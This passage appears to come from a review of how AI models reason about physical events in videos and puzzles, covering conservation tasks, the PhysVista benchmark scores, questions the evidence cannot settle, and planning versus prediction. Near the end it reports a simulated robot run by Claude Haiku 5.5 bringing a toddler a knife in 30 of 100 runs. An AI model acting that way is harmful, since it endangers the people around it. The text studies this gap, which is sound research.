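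To find out why models so often answered "the same", the researchers gave 62 of them the same questions with blank white pictures. The models answered "the same" more than 70% of the time. With the real videos, they gave that answer only about 60% of the time when it was correct, so the videos evidently influenced the answers, but often in the wrong direction. A longer row of coins may look like more coins to the models, as it does to young children.

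The researchers also ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Giving a model 16 frames instead of 3 did not reliably help.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores on coins and straws and made no difference on liquid and playdough.
- Twelve models that first received a definition of conservation still failed when the amount changed.

In the interview with Smith, Yijiang Li concluded that a model can know a physical rule without being able to apply it to events in a video. The third result supports this directly. Li also claimed that the key difficulty is tracking objects through time, but this fits only part of the data. Judging the poured liquid does require seeing whether some stayed behind in the first glass. But anyone can count the coins in the last frame, and the models failed on coins too. Some of the errors must therefore come from counting, comparing, or a habit of answering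 "the same".

Larger models were probably somewhat better at noticing real changes. Among the 112 models, parameter count explained 24% of the variation in accuracy when the amount changed but only 2% when it stayed the same. Luo and colleagues think that larger models are just more inclined to say that something changed, but in that case they should have done worse when nothing changed, and they did not.

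### Predicting the next few seconds

None of the models in that study is newer than late 2025. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in *PhysVista*, comparing their descriptions and predictions on real and AI-generated videos. To test prediction, they showed a model only the beginning of a video and asked what would happen next. To test counterfactual reasoning, they changed a condition, such as replacing an icy surface with a cobbled road, and asked how the outcome would differ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two generations of models from two companies.

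| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the spatial layout | 85.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Putting shuffled frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Naming the mechanism behind an event | 56.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Predicting what happens next | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Answering counterfactual questions | 33.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 49.6 |

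Both companies' newer models are much better than their older ones at ordering frames and naming mechanisms. Counterfactual scores rose by 11 to 13 points but are still below 50%. GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.2 on prediction. It correctly explained why something happened in more than three quarters of the videos, but correctly predicted what would happen next in fewer than half.

The prediction scores may understate the models' ability. Some of the wrong options differ from the right one only in degree, such as whether an object stops just before a line or exactly on it. A model that predicts the right event but misjudges the distance gets no credit. Scoring the event and the degree separately would show how often this happens, and testing people on the same options would show how far the models fall below human performance.

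Another weakness of the counterfactual questions is that no video shows the correct answer, as the held-back ending does for prediction questions. With no video of the car on the cobbled road, Peng and colleagues ranked several candidate answers by plausibility, took the top one, and had people check it. Some answers marked correct may only be more plausible than the alternatives, which could partly explain the low counterfactual scores. A physics simulator would avoid this problem, since testers could change the surface and run the scene again.

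### Knowing what the evidence can't settle

Sometimes the right prediction is that nobody can tell. Suppose someone is about to let go of a box on a tilted board. The box will slide if

tan θ > μ

where θ is the angle of the board and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that says how well the two surfaces grip. A photograph can show the angle but not the grip. Suppose that cardboard on wood has a coefficient somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 (an invented range). At 20 degrees, tan θ is 0.36, which falls inside the range, so the picture doesn't settle whether the box will slide. At 45 degrees, tan θ is 1, and the box will slide whatever the exact grip. A good answer therefore depends on knowing which unknowns matter in this particular case.

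Peng and colleagues included 180 questions of this general kind. Some are about a property that the video can't reveal, such as friction, and others are about an outcome that depends on missing information. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 76.1%. Grok 4 scored 71.7%, GPT-6 Sol scored 60.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.7%.

The fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Sol is too large to be luck with 180 questions. But it may not mean that newer models are more confident than their evidence allows. The correct answer to the questions about outcomes is always "Indeterminate", so a model that always chose it would get every one of them right. Grok 4, for example, may just choose "Indeterminate" more readily. It came second at recognising what a video can't settle, but had the lowest score of all 16 models at predicting what happens next, 23.0%.

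The test therefore can't distinguish good judgement from caution. Testers could fix this by pairing each question the video can't answer with a similar one it can, as with the boards at 20 and 45 degrees. Wang and colleagues' tabletop scenes with hidden objects allow the same kind of check, because a second photograph can answer a question that the first can't.

Models also make the opposite error. Luo and colleagues showed them blank pictures, for which the only sensible answer is that there is nothing to compare, but the models were biased towards answering "the same". This bias persisted when the researchers gave ten of the models "I don't know" as an option.

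### Solving a puzzle without foreseeing the result

All the tests so far ask a model to comment on a scene. Allen (2026), in *Acting Without Knowing*, had models act on one. In a set of virtual physics puzzles, a model places a tool somewhere in a scene so that the objects move differently and reach a goal. It sees what happened and can then try a different placement. Allen used the same puzzles to measure three abilities:

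- **Planning** is choosing a placement that reaches the goal.
- **Prediction** is saying what the model's own placement will do.
- **Transfer** is saying what would happen with placements that the model hasn't tried.

Most benchmarks test only one of the three abilities, so a model that plans well on one benchmark and predicts badly on another may simply have faced harder puzzles on the second. Testing all three on the same puzzles avoids this problem. Allen found that the models sometimes solved varied puzzles, but often wrongly predicted what their own successful placements would do. Their predictions for new placements were partly right and less consistent than people's. How closely the three abilities were related also varied from model to model, which is roughly what we would expect if they were separate abilities.

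A model can solve a puzzle without foreseeing anything if it gets enough attempts. Say that a random placement works one time in ten. Ten random attempts would then solve the puzzle with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

or 65%. A model that nudges the tool towards its best attempt so far would do better still, and it would need only to see whether the last result was closer to the goal. Counting just the first attempt would remove this advantage. Transfer is the hardest of the three abilities to fake, because the model has no earlier result to copy.

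One reply is that people also act well in situations where they predict badly. Many adults who can throw and catch believe that a ball dropped by someone who is walking will fall straight down, when it keeps moving forward as it falls. People also judged Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' towers correctly only about two thirds of the time. If it is normal for people to act well but predict badly, the same pattern in a model doesn't show that it lacks physical understanding.

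This reply is partly convincing for tests that compare models only with a perfect score. It is less convincing for Allen's experiment, where people were given the same puzzles and predicted the effects of new placements more consistently than the models did. The answer format could still explain part of the difference, since a model might place a tool accurately but struggle to describe the result in words. Letting the model mark where each object will end up would test this.

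Prediction also matters more when mistakes can't be undone. Someone can try ten placements in a puzzle that can be reset, but has only one attempt at taking the bottom box from a stack of crockery.

Conversely, a model can know the right thing to do and still fail to do it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the gap appears in models from late 2026, so the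 earlier findings are hard to dismiss as a problem of old models.

The 30 runs alone don't show which step failed. Haiku 5.5 may not have recognised the knife or the toddler, or it may have recognised both but not worked out what could happen next. Just before the robot lets go, testers could ask the model what the robot is holding, who is in front of it, and what will happen if it opens its hand.
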